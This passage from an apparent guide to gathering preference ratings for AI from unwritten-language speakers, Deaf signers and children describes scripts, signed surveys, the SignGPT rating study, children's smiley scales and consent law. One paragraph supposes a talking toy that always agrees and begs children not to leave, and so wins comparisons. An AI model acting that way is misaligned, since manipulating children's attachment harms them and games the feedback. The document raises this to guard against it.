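Researchers can measure any remaining interviewer bias by sometimes playing the same recording as both answers. If one interviewer's raters usually choose the first recording and another's usually choose the second, the interviewers are probably giving cues that influence the choice.

### Languages that people speak but seldom write

Speakers of seldom-written languages, such as the Bambara-speaking graduates, don't necessarily have difficulty with memory or abstract questions. Their difficulty is with the study's materials, which are usually written in French or English first.

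The first decision is which dialect to use, and official bodies often get it wrong. Medhi Thies reports that a health phone line in a region's official language suited its users badly because they spoke other languages. In other projects, even local charities chose words that participants did not use. Maurya took a more careful approach, in which each volunteer consulted three community health workers, who suggested forms of address, picked one of five synthetic voices and listened to sample questions. The majority view was adopted, and the two states ended up with different voices. Recording several versions is often practical. Polly's health service in Guinea, for example, ran in eleven languages.

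Researchers should test each version of the prompts on a few people of different ages and from different villages, because listeners may not understand even ordinary technical words. Listeners in Gurgaon did not understand an instruction to "record" their name, but "speak into the phone" worked. They were also anxious when told to press "any" key and preferred to be told which one.

If the instructions exist only in writing, an interviewer who translates them aloud from French will word them differently each time, and one version may hint at the preferred answer. Interpreters also tend to summarise what people say. The team should agree on the instructions in speech, record them once and treat that recording as the original. A second speaker who has not seen the French text can then explain the recording back in French, which shows what has changed.

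Explanations should use a concrete example that closely matches the real task. In one experiment, 56 people watched a video about using a vacuum cleaner. Both good and poor readers had more trouble when the real task differed from the one in the video. Showing a second example helped the good readers but made no measurable difference for the poor readers. A practice comparison should therefore match a real one in length, voices and way of answering.

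Some people will answer with a story. A woman asked which of two answers gives better advice about a quarrel might describe how her aunt once settled one. The story may support answer A, reject both answers or concern something neither mentions. An interviewer who records it as a choice of A is acting as a proxy rater. It is better to let her finish and then ask her again to choose. If she still does not, the interviewer records no choice and, with her permission, keeps the story as a comment. If the stories people tell often reject both answers, that is a sign that the study is offering the wrong ones.

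### A script for one spoken comparison

The following script is for a face-to-face session after the person has consented. It uses a cup, a spoon, a bowl and a small stone. Nobody has tested this exact wording, and a native speaker should adapt it.

1. The interviewer introduces the task: "You will hear a question that somebody might ask, and then two answers. I did not make the answers. This is not a test of you. I want to know which answer you would rather get."
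2. The interviewer explains the objects: "I will touch the cup during the first answer and the spoon during the second. Then you put the stone beside the one you would rather get."
3. The practice item plays. The question is "How can I keep my flour dry?" The cup's answer is "Put it in a tin with a tight lid, and keep the tin off the floor." The spoon's answer is "Pour a little water over it every evening, and leave the tin open in the rain." If the person picks the spoon, the interviewer asks what each answer said, explains the task again and tries another practice pair.
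4. The person practises declining: "You can also put the stone in the bowl. That means you do not want to choose. You need not say why, and your pay stays the same. Please try it now." Practising this makes it an ordinary move instead of a refusal.
5. The real question plays: "My neighbour's goats keep eating my vegetables. How can I settle this without a quarrel?" The cup's answer is "Go to her alone, when she is not busy. Tell her what you have lost, and offer to mend the fence together." The spoon's answer is "Ask an older person you both respect to speak to her. That way neither of you has to accuse the other." Half the raters hear these two answers in the opposite order.
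6. The interviewer offers a replay, then looks away and says: "If this were your question, which answer would you rather get? Put the stone by the cup, by the spoon or in the bowl."
7. If the stone is in the bowl, the interviewer asks: "Shall we go on, or would you like to say something about the answers?" The interviewer notes "the same", "neither" or "no reason given". Asking this afterwards keeps the first choice to three options.
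8. Whatever the person chose, the interviewer says "Thank you, I have noted that" in the same tone, and only then invites a reason.

On the phone, keys 1, 2 and 3 can replace the cup, the spoon and the bowl. If a person presses a key too early, the system should say that the second answer is still to come. An AI caller should offer to connect the person to a human.

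## Collecting feedback in sign language

A signed rating session follows the same steps as a spoken one, but the organisers have to film most of it. Raters watch a question and two answers in their own sign language, choose by touching or signing, and give any reasons on camera. Preparing this takes time. Mahajan, Walker and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Sign Language-Centric Design of ASL Survey Tools* that they needed well over a month to turn 23 background questions into a survey in American Sign Language (ASL). They estimate that an English survey takes less than half an hour to build once the team has agreed on the questions.

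### What captions, glosses and blurred faces lose

Signers express grammar with their hands, face and upper body at the same time. In ASL, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a shake of the head can make it negative. Signers also use space to convey meaning, so a rater might place the first answer on the left and the second on the right, then point left to show which is better. If the camera cuts off one side of the frame, the recording may not show which answer the rater chose. Blurring the rater's face may make "Is this one better?" look the same as "This one is better."

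Captions don't solve the problem, because a rater who relies on them is judging English. Many developers use glosses, which are written labels for signs, usually English words in capitals. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that 51 relied on glosses. One ASL dataset uses the label PRESENT for both a gift and the current moment, although ASL has a different sign for each. More precise systems give such signs separate labels, but glosses still cannot fully represent signs that point to or depict something. So when a rater explains a choice, the team should ask a Deaf signer for a full translation and check it against the video before deleting the video.

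### Setting up a signed comparison

A fluent Deaf signer should present the instructions and the user's question on video. Animated signers, known as avatars, are cheaper to update but less likeable. In *The Usability of American Sign Language Videos for Presenting Mathematics Assessment Items*, 31 Deaf participants preferred a filmed person to an avatar, apparently because the person was more expressive.

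How to show raters the two answers depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the developer is comparing the content of two English answers, the same signer should record both, just as a spoken study uses one voice. Translating both recordings back into English shows whether the signed versions kept the difference between the answers. If the developer is comparing two systems that generate signing, raters have to see the signing each system produces.

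Signs vary by region, ethnicity and schooling, so a single signer will not suit everyone. Desai and colleagues warn that ASL dictionaries lean towards the signs white people use. One dataset team discarded any sign missing from its predefined list, which could remove signs that Deaf people of colour use in their own communities, even when the team had recruited contributors from those communities. A rating study should have staff who know the local variants and who keep unfamiliar signs in raters' explanations instead of correcting them.

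A signed survey needs a more carefully designed screen than a text survey does. Mahajan and colleagues interviewed five Deaf people who had taken their survey. Some were unsure where to start or whether they had to watch every video, and one had to scroll four times through a page of 17 videos. All five said the survey took too long. One estimated that a signed video might take two minutes to watch, while a transcript would take 10 to 15 seconds to skim. A comparison needs only three videos, one for the question and one for each of two answers, so they can all fit on one screen. Speeding up the videos saves time, but one participant noticed that it made facial expressions easier to miss.

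Raters can touch the video they prefer, or a third button for "neither". Berke, Huenerfauth and Patel (2019), in *Design and Psychometric Evaluation of American Sign Language Translations of Usability Questionnaires*, used a simpler method, playing one signed question at a time while participants marked their answers on paper. If raters also sign their reasons, the session has to pause, because people cannot sign and operate a screen at once. The team should test the recording first, because in one of Mahajan's interviews the video-call software, which was designed around sound, recorded the researcher but not the participant's signing.

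### Testing signed questionnaires

Health and usability researchers have the most experience translating rating questions into sign language. In *PROMIS-deaf profile measure*, Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and colleagues (2020) adapted a widely used set of American health questions. An advisory committee first looked for wording that did not suit deaf people, and the team changed "listen", for example, to "pay attention". Two bilingual translators then put the questions into American Sign Language (ASL), and a third translated them back into English. Finally, a native signer with acting experience performed the questions on camera while two deaf researchers coached.

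Next, the team showed the videos without any English to two groups of four or five signers, most of whom had no education beyond high school. When someone had trouble with a sign, the interviewers tried another version or asked them to suggest one. A preference study could easily copy this step, which is the one most likely to reveal a question that only college graduates understand.

Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer related questions consistently. Its maximum is 1, and 0.70 is a common minimum for comparing groups. In *Design and Psychometric Evaluation of an American Sign Language Translation*, Huenerfauth, Patel and Berke (2017) tested an ASL version of the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements about how easy a product is to use. Berke and colleagues extended that work two years later. An older health measure appears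 in *Challenges in language, culture, and modality* (2006).

| Signed questionnaire | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| System Usability Scale, first test with 30 people (Huenerfauth and colleagues) | 0.69 |
| System Usability Scale, larger test (Berke and colleagues) | 0.90, against 0.91 in English |
| New deaf-specific health scales, 1,354 people (Kushalnagar and colleagues) | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Health measure, up to 105 Deaf people (*Challenges in language, culture, and modality*) | 0.93 |

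Alpha may have risen from 0.69 to 0.90 without any improvement in the translation. Everyone in the first test rated the same website, while the later study added people who rated other products, and alpha tends to rise when the rated products differ more.

In Kushalnagar's study, two existing scales, for physical health and social isolation, did worse, scoring only 0.66 and 0.58. But when 100 participants answered again seven to ten days later, every scale passed the 0.70 threshold for stability.

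These results show that signed questions can work about as well as written ones. They don't establish the reliability of a single choice between two answers, because alpha needs several related questions. A preference study can instead repeat some pairs a week later and count how often raters make the same choice.

Testing a translation only on bilingual colleagues is risky. In the 2006 study, an all-Deaf group scored significantly lower on average than 24 bilingual people. The groups may have differed in health or knowledge as well as in how they understood the questions, but the bilingual results alone would have been misleading.

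### Twelve Deaf raters and a signing chatbot

*SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a signed preference study so far. The team built a model, SignGPT, that translates between ASL and English, then used it to let a chatbot answer signed questions. SignGPT translates the question into English, a small language model (Llama 3.2 1B) writes a one-sentence reply, and SignGPT turns the reply into an avatar's movements. For comparison, the team adapted an older model, MotionGPT, and ran it with the same chatbot.

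The researchers took 1,000 signed questions from How2Sign, a collection of how-to videos translated into ASL. They recruited 12 Deaf ASL users online, aged 20 to 30, with at least ten years of signing experience. Each participant worked remotely on 250 questions over a month, and three participants rated the replies to each question. Participants saw the signed question with its English translation, then both systems' signed replies in random order and without the systems' names.

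Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and for smoothness. For appropriateness, 3 meant the reply was partly related or ambiguous, and 4 meant it mostly answered the question. For smoothness, 1 meant severe jitter and 5 meant no jitter. Each participant gave 1,000 ratings, for a total of 12,000.

| Measure | SignGPT | MotionGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean appropriateness (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 2.71 |
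| Mean smoothness (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 1.26 |
| Replies that GPT-4o judged relevant after translation back into English | 52.2% | 15.7% |

SignGPT was clearly better on both scales, but its signing was smoother than it was meaningful. In one example, someone asked whether a colour was associated with a pain. SignGPT interpreted the question correctly, and the chatbot wrote a reply about the colour blue. But when another model translated the signed reply back into English, the translation was about picking up a brush and brushing fine hairs. The error could have come from the signing or the back-translation, so human ratings are needed.

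### How far to trust those ratings

The English translation helped raters judge a reply even if they had not fully understood the signed question. It may also have raised the scores, because someone who has just read a question about colours can recognise the signs for "red" and "blue" in a reply that would otherwise make little sense. A signer who reads English with difficulty would get less help from the translation.

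Kushalnagar's study gave 614 people health questions in ASL only and 740 people the same questions with English text, and found no difference in how the questions worked. This is some reassurance, but the participants were answering questions about themselves and watching a skilled human signer. English text probably matters more when the signing is poor. Hiding the translation from half of SignGPT's raters would have shown how much it affected their ratings.

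Online recruitment and the narrow age range limit whom the results represent. Older signers, people without a reliable connection and people who learned to sign late might have rated the avatar differently. Adding more questions would not have fixed this, because 3,000 sets of ratings from 12 people reflect only those people's preferences.

The workload was also heavy. If each question and its two replies took two minutes, a participant needed more than eight hours. The researchers sensibly told participants to rate only when rested, but they could also have repeated some early questions at the end to check whether participants' standards had changed. They do not report how well the three raters of each question agreed, although their design makes that easy to calculate.

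Removing the systems' names probably did little to hide which was which. Smoothness averaged 4.35 for one system and 1.26 for the other, so a participant could have learned to tell them apart within a few trials. Participants were told to ignore jitter when judging appropriateness, but people cannot judge the meaning of signing that is too broken to follow. Part of the 0.96-point gap in appropriateness may therefore reflect clearer signing rather than better replies.

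Li, Dong and colleagues used the ratings to evaluate the finished systems, not to train them, and did not ask raters which reply they preferred. A developer could infer preferences from the appropriateness scores, but Bansal's study of written answers found that choices inferred from scores often differ from the choices people make when asked directly. A reward model trained on these pairs of replies might also learn little beyond avoiding jitter. For training, it would be more useful to show people two different replies from the same system, signed equally smoothly, and ask which one they would rather get.

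The questions came from how-to videos, so the study provides little evidence of what signers would ask a chatbot. But it shows that a small group can judge 1,000 signed exchanges from home in a month. The same set-up could produce training data with a direct question about preference, a wider group of raters, and prompts from Deaf people.

### Speaking, touching and signing to assistants

Some deaf people speak, so a developer might hope to collect their feedback through an ordinary voice assistant. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's Alexa with 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use their voice or wanted to use it with assistants. Participants gave Alexa ten commands in each of three ways: speaking directly, speaking to a hidden researcher who repeated the command clearly, and tapping options that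 a language model suggested on a tablet.

On the System Usability Scale (0 to 100), direct speech averaged 59.6, repeated speech 62.5 and touch 63.5, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants could answer the questionnaire in English or in the ASL version that Huenerfauth and Berke had tested.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Alexa made no errors with half the participants but recognized nothing from two others. For the rest, it got between 0.6% and 31% of words wrong. A rating study that accepted only spoken answers would work for some deaf people but exclude others, so researchers should test recognition with each person before relying on it.

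Touch was the easiest method for 45% of participants, but more than half responded negatively to it as a replacement for speech. They complained about two-second delays and about options that moved around or did not include what they wanted. These problems would matter if the study asked people to build an explanation from suggested phrases, but they matter less for a rating task, where a person only has to touch one of two videos.

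In an earlier trial that DeVries and colleagues describe, 23 deaf participants rated signing highest, giving it an average of 71.6, compared with 61.4 for Alexa's built-in touch feature and 56.3 for smart-home apps. A hidden person interpreted the signs, so the score shows how much people might like signing to an assistant that understood them, and current software might do worse. A study can already collect signed answers in a similar way by having a Deaf staff member record them, provided participants know that a person is watching.

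### Whose signing and whose problems

Deaf researchers argue that the field's weaknesses begin before anyone rates an output. Desai and four colleagues, all deaf or hard of hearing, reviewed 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 and found that 64 were mainly about overcoming communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Far fewer treated sign languages as worth studying for their own sake. The team believes this is because hearing researchers who don't sign usually choose the problems.

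Their second criticism is that many datasets contain only interpreters. Of 60 papers on continuous signing, 41 used such datasets. Most interpreters are hearing and learned to sign later in life, and they work under time pressure while following someone else's speech. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10% could fully understand interpreting on television, partly because interpreters often kept the word order of spoken Chinese.

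If both answers come from a model trained on interpreters, a rater choosing between them can only pick the less awkward one, and that choice won't show that both are awkward. Ratings may also be too generous. Tang and colleagues repeat a warning from the Deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder that people who have put up with poor interpreting all their lives may treat an avatar's signing as one more style to get used to. A study should therefore include "neither" as an option, ask some raters to explain an answer in their own signs, and have Deaf linguists check a sample of answers for errors that raters have learned to tolerate.

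In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder (2025) sees the same pattern in newer projects. She points to a British project, also called SignGPT but unrelated to the study above, which received £8.45 million to build a model for British Sign Language. All its principal investigators were hearing, and its data included interpreted broadcasts.

Developers have a reasonable case for starting with such material. AI models need large amounts of data, recordings of everyday signing are scarce, and broadcasts already pair many hours of signing with speech or subtitles. Filming and translating conversations between Deaf people costs much more. Waiting for ideal data could also delay tools that some signers want now. De Meulder reports that some deaf people hope AI will spare them the delays and loss of privacy that come with interpreters.

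Interpreted broadcasts are better suited to early training than to testing. A model can learn many handshapes and movements from interpreters and then adjust to Deaf signers. But if it is also tested against interpreters' signing, it could score worse for signing more like a Deaf person. Developers who begin with broadcasts should at least test on Deaf people's signing and let Deaf raters decide whether the result is acceptable.

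Researchers who recruit Deaf signers must also decide which signers to include. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign late or not at all. Desai and colleagues criticise datasets, including one that two of them helped to build, for accepting only "fluent" signers without explaining what "fluent" means. They also acknowledge that their own education makes them unrepresentative. Similarly, a single Deaf adviser with a doctorate cannot represent signers who left school early.

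### Deaf interviewers, interpreters or written English

A team can communicate with raters through a Deaf interviewer, through a hearing interviewer with an interpreter, or in writing. The table combines the evidence in this section with inferences about rating tasks.

| Channel | Advantages | Risks | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf interviewer who signs the local variety | Can rephrase an unfamiliar sign and notice confusion | May know the rater socially; may word questions differently each time | Explaining the task and discussing reasons |
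| Hearing interviewer with an interpreter | Lets a team work before it has trained Deaf interviewers | Loses detail; adds another person to a private conversation; the rater may not follow the interpreter | Meetings with hearing staff, and sessions where the rater asks for an interpreter |
| Written English | Quick to read, easy to skim and private | Excludes signers who read with difficulty; raters judge English answers | An option for bilingual signers |

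The best evidence on what interpreting loses comes from Mahajan and colleagues. Researchers who signed conducted the interviews in ASL, and a skilled interpreter produced English transcripts, which signing team members then corrected. Four analysts who knew ASL used both the videos and the transcripts, while four who did not used only the transcripts. Even after these corrections, the videos showed pauses and moments of confusion that the transcripts missed, and they allowed more accurate quotations. In a rating study, a long pause before choosing between two answers might mean that the person understood neither.

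Written English suits some signers for some purposes. All five people in those interviews had advanced degrees, read English comfortably, and found it quicker to skim. But one said the ASL survey made them more confident in their answers, because ASL was their first language. If even a highly educated reader notices this difference, English is a poor default for signers who are less comfortable reading it.

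Deaf interviewers are the best first choice, with filmed questions to keep the wording the same for every rater. Teams can check interviewers' signing with the ASL Sentence Reproduction Test, in which people watch and repeat 20 sentences. *Deaf Adults' Health Literacy and Access to Health Information* reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.83 for the test. Using it to select raters would be a mistake, because it could exclude late learners of ASL whose preferences the study needs. Deaf communities are small, so raters should be able to ask for an interviewer they don't know, or to choose by touch while the interviewer looks away.

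Nobody appears to have compared all three channels on the same preference task. Researchers could randomly assign bilingual signers to judge the same pairs through each channel, then have signers who read little English judge those pairs with a Deaf interviewer. If the bilingual signers choose differently in English, developers should adjust for the channel before combining written and signed ratings. If the bilingual signers choose the same way in every channel but the signers who read little English choose differently, recruiting only good readers would still give the wrong result.

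## Asking children directly

Playing answers aloud means a child doesn't have to read them, but the child still has to compare two answers and be willing to tell an adult that one is bad. Very young children often cannot make the comparison, and older ones may be too polite to criticise. Most of the evidence on asking children comes from studies of games, food and pain, not AI. It supports asking children up to about age eight to make a simple choice between two things. A choice remains useful after that, because older children also tend to give high marks on scales.

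### What children can do at each age

The table orders the main methods by the youngest age at which the evidence supports them. The ages are approximate because few studies involved AI, and children of the same age differ considerably.

| Method | What the child does | From about age | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two things | Points to the better one | 5 | Repeated tests with food; some success at 4 |
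| Sorting | Puts a few things in order, such as most to least fun | 5 | Repeated tests with food; agrees with other ratings of games |
| Short interview | Explains a choice, or says what a question means | 5, for concrete questions | Interviews about health questionnaires |
| "Would you do it again?" | Answers yes or no; older children can also answer "maybe" | 5 for two options, 7 or 8 for three | Inferred from health questions; agrees with smiley ratings of games |
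| Co-design | Decides how a system should behave, then tries it | 7 | A classroom study of talking toys |
| Smiley-face scale | Picks a face | 7 or 8 for three faces, 9 or 10 for five | Health questionnaires and game ratings |
| Drawing and stories | Shows what a system might do | 9 in research on AI, though younger children draw too | One classroom study; yields ideas, not comparisons |

Age five is a sensible lower limit for most preference tasks. In *Measuring food liking in children*, Leon, Couronne and colleagues (1999) asked 169 children aged 4 to 10 to judge five biscuits with different jams. The children chose between pairs, ranked the biscuits and rated them, and did each task twice. Four- and five-year-olds did not give repeatable answers, while older children were reliable with all three methods. *Prepared Foods*, a trade magazine, reports that children aged four and over could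 compare two samples for sweetness, but two- and three-year-olds could not. These findings are compatible, because a child can notice which biscuit is sweeter without having a settled preference.

Children under five have real preferences. *Do children really eat what they like* describes a 1979 study by Birch in which preschoolers' rankings of sandwich fillings predicted how much of each they ate, with a correlation of 0.80. This result may not extend to comparing two spoken explanations of why it rains, which, unlike sandwiches, are not concrete or familiar.

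The broadest guidance comes from *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children* (Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues, 2021), a review of 81 studies of how children report on their own health. It recommends that adults answer for children under five, that children aged five to seven get two answer options, and that older children get three. The review is inconsistent about whether three options suit children from age seven or eight. It also recommends that questions for five- to seven-year-olds cover no more than the last 48 hours. In one study, only 40% of children aged four to seven understood "yesterday".

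Coombes and colleagues also want attractive designs, a computer version, separate versions for different ages, results reported in narrow age bands, and interviews to check what children think a question means. Some studies found that eight-year-olds understood scales with four or five steps. But four studies of children aged 8 to 18 tested statistically whether the steps worked in the right order, and three of them found that three steps worked better than five.

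Most of these studies concerned pain or illness, so their age limits may not transfer exactly. Judging two answers just after hearing them requires less memory than reporting a week of headaches, but more comparison. In one study, three-year-olds tended to say "yes" to questions about preferences even when the true answer was "no", a tendency that had disappeared by age five or six. This result probably does transfer, so "Do you like this answer?" is a poor question for the youngest children.

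### The Fun Toolkit and the top face

Researchers who test technology with children often use the Smileyometer, a row of five faces labelled from "Awful" to "Brilliant". Children drew the original faces. The middle face smiles slightly because children saw a straight mouth as bored or annoyed. As a result, three of the five answers are arguably positive. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) recommends using it before an activity, to record what a child expects, and again afterwards.

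The Smileyometer belongs to the Fun Toolkit, which Read and others introduced in 2002. The toolkit also includes the Again Again table, which asks whether the child would like to do something again (yes, maybe or no), and the Fun Sorter, in which children rank several activities. Several studies found that Smileyometer results agreed with those from the other two tools.

Younger children often pick the top face on a rating scale, whatever they are rating. In the first studies, with children aged 6 to 10, about 60% gave top scores both before and after an activity. When children later rated a set of online games, more than 40% of those aged 7 to 9 gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of those aged 12 and 13. A developer could not learn which of two chatbot answers a child prefers if the child gives both the same score.

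Read and Horton ran two new trials with more encouraging results. In the first, nursery children aged three and four completed 117 usable pairs of before-and-after ratings over four weeks. The share of pairs with the top face both times rose from 14% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. Random pointing would give 4%. The children also used the other faces, but adults marked many of the sheets for them. One researcher suspected that some children were just obeying an instruction to point at a face. Another watched a child enjoy an activity and then choose "not very good".

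In the other trial, 135 children aged 8 to 11 each rated three of four tabletop games. Only four children chose the top face every time. The clear favorite, a game with a toy shark that snaps at players' fingers, averaged 4.30 out of 5 after play, while the other games averaged between 3.54 and 3.65.

The ranking of the closer games depended on when children played them. Scores from children who played a game first averaged 3.95 for the card game Top Trumps and 3.58 for bingo. Scores from children who played a game third averaged 3.33 for Top Trumps and 3.73 for bingo. Each average comes from fewer than 40 children, so this reversal could be chance. But the scores for two chatbot answers will often be as close as the scores for these two games.

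In *Animated Scale*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) conclude from earlier work that the Smileyometer is reliable mainly at ages 10 to 12, and modified versions at 9 to 11. These ranges partly reflect which children researchers happened to test. The team also had 62 children aged 7 to 14 try animated faces that nod or shake their heads. Answers to related questions were reasonably consistent (Cronbach's alpha above 0.7), but a question worded in the opposite direction from the others still failed.

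### Five happy faces, or one sticker

Children's smiley-face ratings can hide a strong preference, as Hall, Hume and Tazzyman found in *Five Degrees of Happiness* when they compared two versions of an educational game. In one version children built messages from icons, and in the other they picked text from a menu. Seventy-one children aged 9 to 11 played both and rated them with smiley faces. No child used either of the two negative faces, and the versions scored almost the same. The children then put a gold star on a picture of their favourite. Of the 60 stars counted, 55 went to the icon version, a lead of about 2.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

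The team tried to fix the scale by changing the faces. When the worst face was only slightly unhappy, nobody picked it, even for homework. When the worst face was neutral, four of 26 children picked it, but only for homework. Finally the team made all five faces happy, from a faint smile to a huge grin. Children then used the whole scale, and did so again in a later evaluation with more than 130 children.

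A wider spread of answers isn't necessarily more accurate. Hall and colleagues did not test whether the new faces would have revealed the preference that the stickers revealed. The new faces were all happy, so a child who hated the game could not show it, yet the final evaluation counted low scores as dislike. A child who gives the first item the biggest grin also still cannot show that the second was better. Stickers avoid all these problems, but Hall and colleagues recommend against relying on them alone because they don't show the reasons for a child's choice.

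The "This or That" method applies the same idea to preschoolers by asking them to choose between two products. Read and Horton report that a 2013 evaluation by Zaman and colleagues found it worked better than the Smileyometer at that age. They are not fully convinced, because Zaman's team did not collect ratings before play and the two games were so similar that equal scores may have been correct. The method has some support for choosing between toys, but the evaluation did not test anything like a chatbot's answers.

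Choices can mislead too. At the end of the biscuit study, each child picked a packet to keep, and this choice matched the child's earlier comparisons and rankings better than it matched their ratings. Leon and colleagues think this is because colour sways children more when they see products side by side. A bright picture could similarly sway a child choosing between two AI answers, so the answers should match in appearance as well as in voice.

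Other children can also influence a child's answers. IFT's *conducting sensory research with children* describes an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds saw other children eat certain vegetables, then chose those vegetables despite having disliked them before. Their ratings still showed the change weeks later, with no other children present. Any group discussion should therefore come after each child has chosen alone.

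### What children said about generative AI

Having children choose between answers does not show developers what the children think makes an answer good. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) asked 37 American fifth-graders, aged 9 and 10, to set their own criteria over three one-hour sessions. In the first, the children wrote stories and drew pictures about what AI might do for them. The researchers used these to build six chatbots, for cooking, homework, sports, games, songwriting and theatre, which the children tried in the second session. In the third, the children wrote their criteria and used them to rate each chatbot "best", "average" or "worst".

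Most criteria concerned accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness. The children applied them so differently that averaging their ratings would have hidden their disagreements. One girl rated a chatbot "best" for creativity because it produced designs she would never have thought of, while another called the same output bland and complained that it had no cultural references. One child found a chatbot almost like a real person, and another found it emotionless.

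The children agreed more about explanations. Several disliked long answers, and one called the long paragraphs "intimidating". They also wanted steps more than solutions. A boy stuck on 457 divided by 9 asked for a reminder of how long division works, because getting the exact answer "would be cheating".

That request may partly repeat what adults had taught him. The sessions took place in school, a teacher led the discussions, and the children had just completed a worksheet about when human judgment is better than AI. They might ask for something else at home with homework due. All of them attended the same school, so their criteria are a useful starting list for other studies but don't show what children in general want.

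### Correcting a talking toy

Children also give feedback without a rating task. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 children aged seven to nine at five American schools. Each child brought a toy and used a website called ToyTalk to create an AI version of it. The children answered questions such as what the toy's job was, gave it a personality and rules, and talked to it by typing or speaking.

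Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyse, 48 gave their toys warm qualities such as kindness, and 41 set rules against rudeness. Few mentioned intelligence. Once the toys could talk, about 61% of the children's messages tested them. A third of these tests were about who the toy was, and nearly as many were about what it knew. One child told a toy that its name was Mia, then asked it the next day what its name was.

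The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy failed to behave as the child expected. In 48 of them, children corrected or reminded the toy, or restated what they wanted. In 17, they tested it again, for example by telling it "Your name is Will" and later asking its name. They changed the toy's settings in only three. Developers who want feedback from children this young should therefore look for it in the conversation and not expect them to find a menu or a form.

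A correction is more informative than a smiley face because it shows what went wrong and often what the child wanted instead. But children's corrections aren't always accurate. Nineteen children gave their toys false information, in some cases apparently to see whether the toy would object. One insisted that the caterpillar in a picture book ate two pears on Wednesday, when the book says Tuesday. If a developer treated every correction as fact, the model would learn mistakes like this one.

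Silence is also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues counted an episode only when the record showed what the child expected, so a disappointed child who changed the subject would not be counted. Children may also have corrected the AI unusually often, because the course taught them to look for AI mistakes and teachers could switch on deliberate errors for one lesson.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

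A girl in Dangol's study, whom the researchers call Ava, first imagined an AI that would do her homework so that she could watch films. In the next session she warned that anyone who used AI this way would get no practice. A developer who asked her only once could have trained a model on either view, depending on the session.

Children's preferences deserve weight for several reasons. A child knows which explanation was confusing, whereas an adult who can easily read six paragraphs of it may never notice the problem. Adults who choose for children also have their own interests, such as wanting the child to get good marks or keep quiet for an afternoon. A child who stops using a tutor because it is dull learns nothing more from it, however patient and accurate it is. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires adults to give children's views due weight, according to their age and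 maturity.

But children may reward what is pleasant now over what helps them later, and the same UN convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. In ToyTalk, 24 of 68 children tested the toy's feelings towards them. They asked questions such as "Do you want to be best friends?", and one asked whether the toy wanted their number. A toy that always said yes and begged the child not to leave might win most comparisons. The fifth-graders' criteria had a similar gap. The children had described their fears of depending on AI, but their criteria included nothing about keeping people in control.

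The case for limits is strongest when the harm comes long after the choice, and weakest when children are reporting something only they can observe, such as whether they understood. In Coyne's terms, children should provide evidence about clarity, length, tone and interest, while adults decide about safety, privacy and whether a homework helper gives final answers. Adults can remove unacceptable answers before the session, but after that they should not overrule a child's choice merely because they would have chosen differently.

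Developers can test whether the explanation children prefer also helps them learn. The day after a child chooses between two explanations, the researcher gives the child a similar problem to solve without help. If the children who heard the more popular explanation do worse, the developer should not train a tutor on that preference.

### Permission, assent and data law

Parents who read little can give permission through the spoken procedure described earlier. The child's own agreement, called assent, is a separate decision.

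Assent works better when researchers ask for it twice, because children understand "your ratings" much better after making some. At the end of their study, Hall and colleagues reminded children of its purpose and asked whether they could use the children's data. Read and Horton discussed with the 8- to 11-year-olds what researchers and games companies might do with ratings, then let them decide whether to hand in their sheets. In the nursery trial, the children present could have produced 168 pairs of ratings but handed in 127. Such a gap is a good sign because it suggests that the children could refuse.

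Data-protection law adds duties that depend on the child's age and country. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services aimed at children to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Recordings of a child's voice or face count as personal information. Amended rules, with a compliance deadline of April 2026, also cover voiceprints and face templates, forbid keeping children's data indefinitely, and require separate parental consent for most sharing with other companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rules, has said that sharing a child's data to train AI requires this separate consent. So a parent who lets a child use a homework app has not agreed to let the app's maker pass recordings to a model developer.

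In the European Union, when an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give or authorise that consent if the child is under 16. Member states can lower that age to 13, which is also the age in the UK. India's 2023 data-protection act, which the government is phasing in, treats everyone under 18 as a child. A research ethics board may still want a parent's permission for a 15-year-old who can legally consent to data processing. A study that records children's choices and nothing else about them can have fewer legal duties.

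### A session for seven-year-olds

In this plan, one child works with one adult to rate a homework helper's spoken answers, in sight of a parent or teacher. The session uses six pairs of answers and should take about 20 minutes. The practice question adapts one from a robot study in which children tried out a smiley scale by rating ice cream, broccoli and a stubbed toe. The plan as a whole is untested.

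| Step | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Say: "Your parent says you can do this, but you decide. Show me this card if you want to stop." Let the child practise using the card. | The child looks to the adult for the answer, or nobody in a whole class ever declines | Offer an equally enjoyable activity and ask again |
| Ask: "Which would you rather have, an ice cream or a stubbed toe?" | The child picks the toe and isn't joking | Explain again; if it still fails, play a game instead |
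| Play a question and two short answers in the same voice, showing a different coloured card for each answer. | The child cannot say what either answer was about | Shorten the answers |
| Say: "Put a sticker on the one that would help you more, or on the grey card if you can't choose." Look away. | The child always picks the last answer, or always the same colour | Explain again; change the order and colours between pairs |
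| For each answer, ask: "Would you want help like that again, yes or no?" | The child says yes to everything | Ignore these answers and keep the stickers |
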